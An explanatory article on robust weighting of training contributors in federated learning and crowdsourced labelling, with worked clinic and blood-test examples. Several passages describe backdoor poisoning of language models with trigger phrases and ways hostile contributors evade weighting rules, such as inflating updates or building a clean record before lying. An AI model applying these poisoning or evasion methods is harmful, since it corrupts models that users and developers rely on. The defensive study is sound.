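# Down-weighting unreliable training contributors while keeping their rare valuable examples

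## Kinds of unreliable contributor and what a weight does

The training examples for most large models come from many contributors. A contributor is any person, organisation or device that supplies training examples, labels or changes to the model itself (papers also say client, worker or source). Some contributors make a lot of mistakes, and a few may want to damage the model. One remedy is down-weighting, which keeps their data in the training set but makes them count for less. However, a few honest and accurate contributors hold data unlike anybody else's, and these data also show the usual symptoms of bad data, such as large errors or disagreement with the majority. If down-weighting also reduces the weight of these contributors' data, the model may never learn the cases that only they could supply.

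### Training as a weighted sum

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as w. A loss measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. For a model that names diseases, the loss is near zero when the model gives the correct disease a high probability and large when it gives a wrong one a high probability. Training searches for the w with the smallest average loss.

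When the examples come from K contributors, the average splits into one term for each. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wrote it as

f(w) = (n₁/n) F₁(w) + (n₂/n) F₂(w) + … + (n_K/n) F_K(w)

where F_k(w) is the average loss on contributor k's own examples, n_k is the number of examples that contributor holds, and n is the total. The fractions n_k/n are weights, and they make every example count equally. Nothing forces that choice. Anyone training the model can put other numbers a_k in their place, and the search will then favour values of w that suit the contributors with large a_k.

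The search uses the gradient, ∇f(w), which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, w ← w − η∇f(w), where η sets the step size. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so contributor k's pull on the model at each step is −a_k∇F_k(w). A weight therefore changes the size of a contributor's pull but not its direction.

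### How contributions arrive

Sometimes a contributor supplies only labels, as when a crowd worker names the disease in a photograph. Language models learn first from documents, mostly public web pages, and later from example answers, which companies often collect from outside contractors. They also learn from preference judgments. A person marks the better of two answers, and training makes answers of that sort more likely. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these as routes an attacker could use, though its experiments cover only documents and example answers.

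In federated learning, which McMahan and colleagues at Google proposed for phones, the examples stay on the contributor's device and the server never sees them. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a typical round. The server sends the current model to a selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back an update, which is the resulting change in parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round. On phones, a round involves 50 to 5,000 devices, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds. If each device takes a single gradient step, its update is −η∇F_k(w), so weighting the updates is equivalent to weighting the losses. With several local steps, the equivalence is only approximate.

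This arrangement is no longer limited to phones. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained on updates from unvetted participants, and *Agora* (2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributor nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained over the internet in 40 days. Participants in both runs supplied computing power and worked on public web text. Their honesty was in doubt, but their data varied much less than records from different hospitals would.

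Contributors' data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each contributor's examples amount to a random draw from the common pool. Contributor k's loss F_k(w) then equals the overall loss f(w) on average, so a contributor with plenty of data whose loss is far from the others' is suspicious for that reason alone. If the data are non-IID, the equality fails, and F_k can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f even when no one has done anything wrong.

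*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists five ways for this to happen:

- The inputs differ: people write the same words with different slants and stroke widths.
- The labels differ in frequency: kangaroos appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos.
- The same label covers different-looking things: a parked car in winter is under snow in some places only.
- The same input gets different labels, because people's preferences and regional habits differ.
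- Some contributors simply hold far more data than others.

When contributors label the same input differently, it is hard to tell whether any of them is wrong. Two clinics that follow different diagnostic conventions will disagree about identical photographs, and the labels alone can't distinguish this from one clinic making mistakes. Preference judgments often present the same problem. Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*, found no consensus on how to classify or quantify non-IID data, meaning data whose distribution differs between contributors, so data described as "highly heterogeneous" in one experiment may be only mildly so by the standards of another.

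### Ordinary, careless, unusual and hostile contributors

An ordinary contributor is honest and mostly accurate, and its data is much like everyone else's. The other kinds differ from it for reasons unrelated to one another, but each can appear as an outlier.

A careless contributor is honest but supplies many errors. Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection of 16,577 skin photographs, took its diagnoses from captions in two online atlases. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) had medical crowd workers check whether each label was "clearly wrong", and counted 5,346 as wrong, 32 per cent of the collection. That figure is uncertain, because dermatologists who rechecked a sample agreed with the crowd's verdict on 67 per cent of it. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports 2,498 pairs of highly similar images in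 the same collection with different diagnoses. A photograph whose label contradicts that of a near-identical image is an obvious outlier, but many errors are much harder to spot. The best automatic detector that Gröger and colleagues tried scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Some of the wrong labels also involved rare conditions, so bad labels and rare cases can occur together.

An unusual contributor is honest and accurate, but its data differ from most others'. The rare examples worth keeping are its correct examples from parts of the data that few contributors cover. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* describes a model for collagen VI–related dystrophies, a group of rare muscle diseases, trained on datasets from two institutions, the NIH and UCL, because data on such diseases are scarce. Suppose either institution joined a pool of ninety-nine general hospitals. A model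 trained on few examples of the disease would have a high loss on that institution's images, and the institution's gradient would differ in direction from almost all the others. If contributors were judged only by loss and gradient direction, the institution would look broken.

A hostile contributor chooses its data or updates to damage or steer the model. Papers call it Byzantine if it may send anything. Souly and colleagues tested such an attack on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens (word fragments). After training on 250 of these documents, every model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that made it write gibberish when the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens.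 Across model sizes, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Random tokens are about as outlying as text gets, but the same researchers also planted a backdoor by pairing harmful questions that contained a trigger with answers that complied. These examples would be less conspicuous to a filter that looks for broken text.

*FairRFL* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes selfish contributors, participants in federated learning who mean no harm but want the shared model to work best on their own data. In its worked example, five contributors each send an update of two numbers. If all are honest, the average is (−0.13, 0.60). The selfish one, whose honest update would be (0.40, 0.90), estimates from earlier rounds what the other four will send and submits (3.04, 2.42), which moves the average to its own honest update.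 That submission is about four times as long as the honest one, so to the server it resembles an attack.

In experiments on images and motion-sensor data, Augello and colleagues found that a selfish contributor could raise accuracy on its own data by up to 39 per cent. When 15 of 50 contributors tried this at once, their efforts largely cancelled out and accuracy fell for everyone. Augello and colleagues still argue against expelling selfish contributors, because the model would then do badly for people with similar data.

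These labels describe a contributor's conduct over a period of time, and two can apply at once. For example, a clinic with rare patients can also be sloppy. *FLARE* (2025) warns that fixed rules for judging reliability may permanently exclude honest participants because of temporary network problems, and may miss attackers who adapt to the rules.

### One hundred clinics

In a hypothetical example, 100 clinics train one model to name skin diseases from photographs. This setting is fairly realistic, since *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* gives the shortage of images of rare skin cancers, and privacy limits on sharing them, as reasons for trying federated learning. Eighty clinics are ordinary. Ten are careless and mislabel many images. Five unusual clinics treat a rare disease that the others never see, and they label it correctly. Five hostile clinics submit pictures of that same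 disease labelled as harmless. Each clinic holds 1,000 images, so each starts with a weight of 1/100.

If the server removes one clinic, the other 99 weights rise from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent. The removed clinic's loss drops out of the sum, so the model's errors on that clinic's images, however large, no longer raise it. If the server halves the weight instead, the clinic's share falls to 0.5/99.5, about half a per cent, and any improvement on its images lowers the sum by roughly half as much. At full weight, its loss counts the same as any other clinic's, whatever its data contain.

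One clinic in a hundred hardly affects the average, but a whole group does. The table gives each group's share of the training sum, with the weights rescaled to add up to one.

| Treatment | Ordinary (80) | Careless (10) | Unusual (5) | Hostile (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all at full weight | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Halve all 20 that stand out | 88.9% | 5.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Remove all 20 that stand out | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
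| Remove only the hostile five | 84.2% | 10.5% | 5.3% | 0% |

Whether halving the weight of every suspicious clinic helps depends on which clinics pull the model in opposite directions. Suppose a single parameter governs how readily the model names the rare disease, and at a given step each of the five unusual clinics pulls it up by 1 while each of the five hostile clinics pulls it down by 1. The remaining ninety clinics have no images of the disease and do not affect the parameter. At full weight the pulls sum to (5 − 5)/100 = 0, so the model learns nothing about the disease. The sum is still zero if all ten weights are halved or all ten clinics are removed. To change the result, a rule has to separate the two groups. Removing the five hostile clinics gives a pull of 5/95, about 0.05, in the right direction, while removing the five unusual ones by mistake gives an equal pull in the wrong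 direction. Real networks are more complicated, because their parameters serve many diseases at once and the pulls change during training, but reducing the weights of two opposed groups equally still doesn't change the balance between them.

A weight's effect also depends on what the contributor sends. If the server halves a hostile clinic's weight, the clinic can cancel the change by doubling its update. Lidin and colleagues guarded against oversized updates by scaling each one relative to the median length. This is a simple form of robust aggregation, the family of rules that limit the effect of outlying updates. Weights based on dataset size can also be manipulated, because the server may have to rely on the contributor's own report of how much data it holds. A clinic with 1,000 images that reports 10,000 raises its weight from 1 per cent to just over 9 per cent. *Local Data Quantity-Aware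 Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) addresses this problem.

### Two opposite errors

A weighting rule can err by trusting bad data or by losing rare data, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured both errors in the same federated experiments, with ten honest and four hostile participants in each attacked round. One existing rule, which screens updates by their length, discarded 61 to 69 per cent of the hostile updates, depending on the dataset, but also 22 to 36 per cent of the honest updates from the fifth of participants with the highest losses. Another rule, which checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of the known classes, discarded at most 6 per cent of those high-loss honest updates but only 14 to 37 per cent of the hostile ones.

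The test put the length rule at a disadvantage because Sun and colleagues were studying a kind of training that deliberately enlarges the updates of participants with high losses, so that the model serves them better. A rule that discards long updates is bound to discard theirs. Sun and colleagues' own method did much better on hostile updates and lost no more than a tenth of the honest high-loss ones, using a trusted set, a small collection of examples known to be good. Surveys report the same confusion in more ordinary settings. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) notes that outlier detectors may not reliably distinguish natural variation from attack, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cautions that removing outliers can flag harmless participants when data differ strongly.

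Two families of method may improve on a simple cut-off. One, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, models the data as mostly good with a small portion of arbitrary data mixed in. The other sets weights by influence, an estimate of how much the model would change if one example counted slightly more. Can either method distinguish the ten honest but careless clinics from the five that are attacking the model? And how well do these methods protect the model when the honest clinics' data differ from one another?

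## Choosing a model of the bad data

Any weighting rule depends on an assumption about where bad data come from and how much of them there is. Most of the theory starts from the Huber contamination model, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Each data point comes from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the distribution of interest, ε is the share of bad data, and Q can be any distribution whatsoever. In other words, chance decides separately for each point whether it is good or bad. A good point is then a random draw from P, and a bad one is a random draw from Q. The analyst sees the points but not which kind each one is. Huber's paper, reprinted as *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1992), applied this to a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an unknown centre, and the most robust estimates turned out to be compromises between the mean and the median.

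Bad data are common enough to need a model. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, cited a spot check of medical data at one clinic that found gross errors in 8 to 12 per cent of values. Hampel's causes of gross error include blunders in measuring, wrong decimal points, copying errors and accidentally measuring "a member of a different population". The last is an odd one to include, because the measurement is correct but the patient isn't one of those under study. This early survey therefore already grouped rare cases with mistakes.

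### From random slips to targeted replacement

In Huber's model, the bad points are independent of one another and of the good points. Hostile contributors have no reason to respect either restriction, and statisticians have developed stronger models without these restrictions.

| Model | How the bad points arise | A failure it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's | Each point has the same chance ε of being bad, independently of the rest | Typing slips and stray mislabels |
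| Fixed (oblivious) outliers | The bad points may be related to one another, but nobody chooses them by looking at the good ones | A miscalibrated camera, or poisoned web pages that an attacker posts before a crawl |
| Outliers chosen after seeing the data | An attacker adds bad points that depend on the good ones | A federated contributor that estimates the others' updates before sending its own |
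| Replacement | An attacker reads the whole dataset and overwrites any share ε of it | An intruder who can edit the pooled data |

The 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues fit the second row, since whoever writes them doesn't need to know which other documents will be in the training set. The third row is close to a framework in *Selected topics on robust statistical learning theory* (Lerasle, 2019), which assumes nothing about the outliers and so allows them to depend on everything else.

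Kamath (2025) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that a Huber adversary can only add points, while an adversary who replaces points can also remove them. In the example of the hundred clinics, an intruder who can overwrite 5 per cent of the pool can delete every correct image of the rare disease, and re-weighting the remaining data cannot recover those images.

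*Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (Bateni and Dalalyan, 2019) also describes "parameter contamination", in which outliers come from the same family of distributions as the good points but with a different parameter. A clinic whose patients are older than everyone else's would produce such data. This model is the closest match for an unusual contributor, but the theory still counts that contributor's data as contamination.

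The choice between these models often makes little difference, though some tasks are more sensitive to it. Bateni and Dalalyan report that, for estimating the mean of a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the best achievable error under replacement is at most a logarithmic factor worse than under Huber's model. For testing a hypothesis about a mean, however, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) found sharp separations between fixed and adaptive outliers.

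### Nine blood tests

Suppose nine clinics each send in one patient's result from the same blood test:

9, 10, 10, 11, 10, 9, 11, 10, 50

The mean is 14.44, which is higher than eight of the nine results. The median, the middle value when the results are in order, is 10.

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of bad data that can make its error arbitrarily large. For the mean it is 1/n, because one value can drag the mean anywhere. For the median of nine values it is 5/9. If four results go to infinity, the fifth in order is still a genuine one. (Some authors give the largest share that an estimator tolerates, which in large samples is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median.)

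A low breakdown point is alarming only if bad values can be huge. Bateni and Dalalyan studied data made up of proportions, such as the vote shares that constituencies report, where a few of the reports may be rigged. A rigged share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a small fraction of rigged reports moves the average only a little. Bateni and Dalalyan proved that the plain average achieves the best possible error for such data, up to a constant factor.

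Discarding anything more than three standard deviations from the mean would not remove the 50 from the blood tests. The 50 inflates the standard deviation to 13.4, so it is only 2.66 standard deviations above the mean. No value in a sample of nine can be more than 2.67 standard deviations from the mean. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, warns that some rejection rules cannot remove even one distant outlier out of 20. A safer measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the values from their own median. The distances here are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 40, so the MAD is 1. Multiplying it by 1.483 makes it comparable with a standard deviation for normal data.

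Hampel's influence function measures something finer than breakdown, the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at one value x. In the notation of Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, it is

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

where T(F) is the estimate for distribution F, and Δₓ is a distribution that always returns x. This is Huber's model with a vanishingly small ε and all of Q at one point. For the mean, IF(x) is x minus the mean, which grows without limit. For the median it has a fixed size, and only its sign depends on x.

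Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, shows that when the contaminated fraction ε is small, the worst-case bias is roughly ε times the largest absolute value of the influence function. For the median of normal data with 5 per cent contamination, this gives 0.063 standard deviations, compared with an exact value of 0.066. Huber compared influence and the breakdown point to tests of a bridge, where influence is the effect of a slight disturbance and the breakdown point is the size of disturbance that brings the bridge down. Machine-learning researchers later applied the influence function to single training examples.

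### The weights of Huber and Tukey

Huber's estimator is a weighted mean in which a value's weight depends on its residual r, its distance from the current estimate:

w = min(1, k/|r|)

Values within k of the estimate get full weight, and values farther away get a weight of k divided by their distance from it. A common choice of k is 1.345 times the scaled MAD, here 1.345 × 1.483 = 1.99. If the first estimate is the median, 10, the value 50 has a residual of 40 and a weight of 1.99/40, about 0.05, while the other eight values keep a weight of 1. The weighted mean is then (80 + 0.05 × 50)/8.05, or about 10.25. Repeating the calculation with this new estimate changes almost nothing.

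Choosing a cut-off of k = 1.345 means making a guess about ε, the share of contaminated data. Loh derives the equation that links the best k to ε, and 1.345 solves it when ε is about 6 per cent. An analyst who expects more bad data should use a smaller k.

Other rules reduce the weight to zero. Tukey's biweight sets w = (1 − (r/c)²)² for |r| < c and w = 0 beyond. The usual c is 4.685 times the scaled MAD, which gives c = 6.95 here. The table shows how the estimates change with the ninth result.

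| Ninth result | Mean | Median | Huber estimate | Its Huber weight | Biweight estimate | Its biweight weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.56 | 10 | 10.25 | 0.42 | 10.17 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 14.44 | 10 | 10.25 | 0.05 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 564.44 | 10 | 10.25 | 0.0004 | 10.00 | 0 |

Once the ninth result is beyond the cut-off, making it more extreme does not change the Huber estimate. Its weight times its residual always equals k there, so its pull is capped but never disappears. The biweight removes the pull of distant values completely, and Hampel considers it usually as good as Huber's rule or better. Huber's rule typically loses 10 to 20 per cent in efficiency when outliers are present, roughly equivalent to discarding that share of the data. However, a false result of 15 shifts the biweight estimate more than a false result of 5,000 does, so an attacker who knows the rule will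 submit moderately false results.

The biweight can also have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. If the calculation starts at 50 instead of 10, the other eight results all lie beyond the cut-off and get weight zero, the 50 gets weight one, and the estimate stays at 50. The same can happen in training, where the starting point is the current model, and this matters a lot for rare examples. A model that has not yet learned a rare disease has large errors on it, so a rule whose weights fall to zero would prevent it from ever learning the disease. Huber's rule would still give those examples a small, steady pull in the right direction.

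When a model predicts an output from an input, weighting by residual doesn't fully limit an example's pull, because the pull also depends on the input. In linear regression the pull is proportional to the capped residual times the input, so an example with an extreme input can still have an enormous effect. Hampel calls such examples leverage points and says they "may be most informative or most detrimental". Statisticians can limit their effect by also down-weighting unusual inputs, but then a rare image loses weight even if its label is right and the model already predicts it well.

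The 50 could be the clinic's typo for 10, a number the clinic invented, or a real result from a patient with a rare disorder. If it is real, it is the most useful number in the sample. Both formulas depend on the value only through r, which is the same in all three cases, so the Huber weight is 0.05 each time.

### How a rare disease disappears into Q

A better formula for the weight would not solve this, because the problem lies in the contamination model itself. To see why, split the data into three parts. Let M be the distribution of ordinary examples, R that of correct examples of a rare disease, and B that of bad examples, whether careless or hostile. If R has share α and B has share β, the data come from

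D = (1 − α − β)M + αR + βB

Suppose first that α + β is no larger than ε. Then D fits Huber's model in at least three ways:

- **Only ordinary examples are good.** P = M, and Q = [(ε − α − β)M + αR + βB]/ε.
- **Ordinary and rare examples are good.** P = [(1 − α − β)M + αR]/(1 − β), and Q = [(ε − β)P + βB]/ε.
- **Ordinary and bad examples are good.** P = [(1 − α − β)M + βB]/(1 − α), and Q = [(ε − α)P + αR]/ε.

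In each case Q is a valid distribution, since its parts are non-negative and sum to one, and (1 − ε)P + εQ equals D. A rule that uses only the data receives only draws from D, so it behaves the same whichever description is true, and collecting more data doesn't help. Choosing between the descriptions requires an assumption about P or information from outside the data. For example, requiring P to be a single bell curve would put a separate cluster of rare patients in Q by definition.

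The second and third descriptions require even less, only that β and α respectively be no larger than ε. In the clinic example, the unusual and the hostile clinics each supply 5 per cent of the images. With ε = 0.05, Q can consist of either the hostile images or the unusual but correct ones, with the other group left in P. With ε = 0.10, Q can hold both groups. When an analyst raises ε to guard against attack, the model also allows a rule to discard a larger honest group.

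Hampel's 1973 survey states that robust methods are meant to describe the bulk of the data. It warns against using them when the quantity itself varies widely and the analyst wants its true average, as with incomes. A few very rich people are not errors, and an average income that leaves them out is wrong. Rare diseases pose the same problem for someone who wants a model to work for every patient.

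### The error that more data cannot remove

Even for the good distribution P, contamination sets a limit on accuracy. Take a Gaussian with d dimensions, unit variance in each and an unknown mean, and n data points. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that no estimator can guarantee a squared error below the order of

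d/n + ε²

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample size n grows. The second does not depend on n and arises because contamination can make two different means produce identical data.

Let P₁ and P₂ be two Gaussians with slightly different means. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If that distance is ε/(1 − ε), an adversary facing P₁ can choose a Q₁ that adds probability exactly where P₂ has the higher density, and an adversary facing P₂ can do the reverse. Both mixtures then equal (1 − ε) times the larger of the two densities at each point. The estimator returns the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it is wrong by at least half the distance between the means. That distance is proportional to ε, so the squared error in that case is at least proportional to ε².

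With ε = 0.05 in one dimension, the two means can be 0.132 standard deviations apart, so an error of 0.066 is unavoidable. This equals the worst-case bias of the median given earlier, so the median does as well as possible here. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, the two terms are equal at n = 4,000, and after that more data of the same quality helps less and less.

High dimensions make the limit harder to reach. Chen and colleagues showed that the simplest approach, taking the median of each coordinate separately, has a contamination error term of dε² instead of ε², where d is the number of dimensions. For an update with a million parameters and ε = 0.05, that is 2,500 instead of 0.0025. Tukey's generalisation of the median to many dimensions achieves the ε² rate but is impractical to compute. According to Kamath, fast methods whose contamination error does not grow with the dimension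 appeared only in 2016.

All these guarantees concern P. If the rare disease is in Q, misdiagnosing every patient who has it doesn't count as an error. A method can therefore meet the best possible bound and still produce a model that is useless to the five unusual clinics.

### Is the model too pessimistic?

Letting Q be anything means planning for the worst case, and most errors are less harmful than that. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) describes weaker models in which the inputs are clean and the errors in the outputs are oblivious, meaning independent of the inputs. Under Huber's model with a fixed share of bad data, the estimation error never shrinks to zero. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) notes that with oblivious errors it can, even if most of the data are bad. Roughly, if the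 clean points lie exactly on a line and the errors scatter independently of the input, the line still stands out when most points are off it.

This objection is fair for random slips, but the weaker assumption is wrong for most other bad data. The hostile clinics mislabel only one disease, so their errors depend entirely on the input. Honest errors often depend on it too, because people confuse diseases that look alike. Under the weaker models, fast algorithms also appear to need more data than is statistically necessary.

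Huber's model therefore seems a sensible default for limiting the damage that unknown contributors can do, but a poor basis for deciding whose data to drop. It is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that all good data come from a single distribution P. When honest contributors' data differ, rules for combining their updates break down at a smaller share of bad contributors.

### What could break the tie

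A single pool of numbers does not contain enough information to distinguish a typing slip, a lie and a rare patient. Repeating the measurement is often the easiest way to get more. Hampel gives the example of a survey point that appears to have moved, where "some redundancy (or experience)" is necessary to tell a measuring error from a real shift in the ground. A second blood test on the same patient would expose a typing slip, but it should come from another laboratory in case the first clinic is lying and repeats its lie. Several doctors can label the same photograph, although they may all make the same mistake if the disease is rare enough.

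If every point has at least an even chance of being bad, estimation is generally impossible, but a small trusted set can make it possible again. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) discusses this case as semi-verified learning. The trusted set has to include the rare disease, though, because a set from ordinary clinics contains nothing that would show which of the two conflicting labels is right.

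Behaviour during training can also help distinguish rare valuable examples from bad data. Correct examples of a rare disease have something in common, so learning from some of them should lower the loss on the others. Random mislabels share no such pattern, but carefully poisoned examples do, so this method is better at detecting careless contributors than malicious ones.

Finally, the server can usually identify which contributor sent each result. A single result of 50 is hard to judge by itself, but a clinic that has sent hundreds of results has a track record, and a clinic that specialises in blood disorders has a good reason to send unusual ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues replace Huber's single ε with a separate error rate for each data point, and suggest that past performance can often provide an upper bound on these rates. A good record is less reliable if the contributor may be hostile,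 because a hostile contributor can send accurate data for months before sending anything false.

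## Estimating each contributor's error rate and setting a weight

A server that records who sent each example can estimate how often each contributor is wrong and give less weight to those with higher error rates. It can base the estimate on a contributor's answers to questions with known answers, agreement with other contributors, or the distance between the contributor's data and a trusted set, though each of these can make an honest specialist look unreliable.

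### How much an accurate labeller should count

Suppose several people label the same photograph as harmful or harmless, and labeller i is right with probability pᵢ. If their errors are independent and the two labels are equally likely beforehand, the best way to combine their answers is a vote with weights

wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

One rule weights each labeller's vote by the logarithm of the odds that the labeller is right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush and study how it performs when the labellers' accuracies are only estimates.

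A labeller with 90 per cent accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60 per cent accuracy has a weight of 0.41. Five independent labellers at 60 per cent have a combined weight of 2.03, so they are outweighed even when all five disagree with the accurate one. In those cases the accurate labeller is right only 54 per cent of the time. A sixth labeller at 60 per cent who sided with the five would reverse the decision.

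Someone who guesses at random has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 10 per cent of the time has a weight of −2.20, so the rule reverses their answers, which are then as informative as those of a labeller who is right 90 per cent of the time. A saboteur who nearly always lies is therefore useful once the server has estimated their error rate, and much less dangerous than one who lies about a single disease.

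This weighting assumes that labellers make their errors independently. If the five weaker labellers learned from the same faulty textbook, they will make the same mistakes, and together they should count for little more than one person. Labellers who coordinate their answers violate this assumption deliberately.

### Check questions

The server can estimate pᵢ by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. If a labeller gets k of m right, the obvious estimate is k/m, but this gives a labeller who gets 20 of 20 right an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight.

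Berend and Kontorovich point out that no rule based only on a labeller's k correct answers to m check questions is best for every possible set of true accuracies. When check questions are few, one option they analyse is the weight k/m − ½, which stays finite but makes poor use of very good labellers. A labeller at 90 per cent would get 0.4 and the five at 60 per cent would get 0.5 between them, so the five would now win. A Bayesian rule, which starts from a prior belief about accuracy, also keeps the weights finite but makes better use of very good labellers. If the prior treats every accuracy as equally likely, the weight is ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)), which is 3.04 for 20 right out of 20 but only 0.69 for one out of one.

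The number of questions the server needs depends on their purpose. Twenty will expose most careless labellers, because someone who is wrong 30 per cent of the time would answer all 20 correctly less than once in a thousand attempts. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 2 per cent takes about 150 answers with no mistakes.

Check questions measure accuracy only on the cases they cover. If one question in 20 concerns the rare disease, a hostile clinic can answer the other 19 correctly, lie about that one and still score 95 per cent. A clinic that treats only the rare disease may do badly on the 19 common cases, even though it labels its own images perfectly. Labellers who recognise the check questions can also answer those carefully and rush the rest.

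### Agreement without an answer key

Often nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, and found a way to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the patient's true response. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simplified version in which each labeller has a single accuracy. It works as follows:

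1. Guess the label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeller's accuracy as the share of their labels that match the guesses.
3. Use those accuracies to recalculate the probability of each label, with the log-odds weights above.
4. Return to step 2, counting each match by its probability, and continue until the estimates settle.

Suppose labellers A, B and C mark the same ten photographs. They all agree on three. On the other seven, A is the odd one out once, B twice and C four times. The majority labels match A's on nine photographs, B's on eight and C's on six, so the first accuracy estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. On the photograph where A disagrees with both of the others, A's weight of 2.20 exceeds their combined 1.79, so A's label becomes the more probable one, at 60 per cent. The next accuracy estimates are 0.89, 0.76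 and 0.50, which give C a weight close to zero.

Dawid and Skene's method can do much better than a majority vote when most labellers are useless. Suppose ten of 100 labellers are always right and the rest guess. A majority vote gets about 15 per cent of two-way labels wrong, because wrong guesses sometimes outnumber right ones by more than ten. Gao and Zhou proved that the method's error shrinks exponentially with the number of experts, but their guarantee requires more than n² items for n labellers, or over 10,000 in this example.

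Agreement alone can't establish which of two opposite answers is true, because the model would fit the data equally well if every inferred label and every accuracy were reversed. Gao and Zhou resolve this by assuming that the average labeller is right more than half the time. When most labellers make the same mistake about a disease, the method treats that mistake as the correct answer and marks the specialist who disagrees as wrong.

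A specialist can lose influence even if the others make no systematic mistake. Gao and Zhou describe an example by Nihar Shah in which half the labellers are 80 per cent accurate on common items and guess on rare ones, while the other half are 80 per cent accurate on rare items and guess on common ones. With 100 labellers and 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are rare, the first group is right 79.7 per cent of the time overall and the second 50.3 per cent, so their log-odds weights are about 1.37 and 0.012. On a rare photograph, the 50 guessers therefore have more than 100 times the weight of the 50 specialists, and the result is close to chance. A simple majority vote would get fewer than one in a thousand of the rare photographs wrong, because the guesses roughly cancel and the specialists' votes decide the result.

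This failure barely shows in the overall error rate, because wrong labels on half the rare photographs affect only half a per cent of the collection. Dawid and Skene's original model is more flexible than the single-accuracy version. It gives each labeller a table with a probability for each combination of true and reported answer, so it can represent a clinic that confuses only two diseases. Gao and Zhou expect such tables to help with mixed expertise, but nobody knows in advance which labellers are expert in what, and this remains the main difficulty.

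The method can reverse honest votes on preference judgments, where labellers can disagree without anyone being wrong. Suppose most labellers like short answers, a minority like long ones, and the two groups choose differently on 60 per cent of pairs. The algorithm will estimate the minority's accuracy at about 40 per cent and give each of them a weight of −0.41, so every vote they cast counts in favour of the answer they rejected. Showing each labeller some pairs twice would be a fairer way to test whether they are careful, since someone with unusual but stable preferences will usually make the same choice again.

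### Distance from a trusted set

Agreement requires several people to label the same item, and the hundred clinics all hold different photographs. The server can instead compare each clinic's data with a trusted set. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure the difference by a quantity called the discrepancy:

dₖ = max over h of |error of h on contributor k's data − error of h on the trusted set|

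Here h ranges over all the models that training could produce. The discrepancy is large if some model does well on one dataset and badly on the other. With two classes, the server can estimate the discrepancy by reversing the labels in one dataset and training a classifier on both together. If the classifier fits the combined data well, it does well on one original dataset and badly on the other.

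Konstantinov and Lampert then choose weights aₖ, which are non-negative and sum to one, to minimise

Σ aₖdₖ + γ √(Σ aₖ²/nₖ)

where nₖ is the number of examples from contributor k. The first term favours contributors that resemble the trusted set. The second favours using as many examples as possible. If γ is very large, every example counts equally, and if γ is near zero, only the closest contributor counts. Between these extremes, the weight per example falls in a straight line as the discrepancy rises, and reaches zero at a cut-off.

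In one experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert trained classifiers to tell positive from negative reviews of 957 products. For each product, they used 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product. Their method averaged 28.9 per cent error, compared with 30.1 per cent for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 per cent for training on all reviews with equal weight. Training with a Huber-type loss on all the reviews, regardless of source, did worst, at 35.3 per cent. They suspect that the training got stuck at a poor solution, so that figure is weak evidence against Huber's approach.

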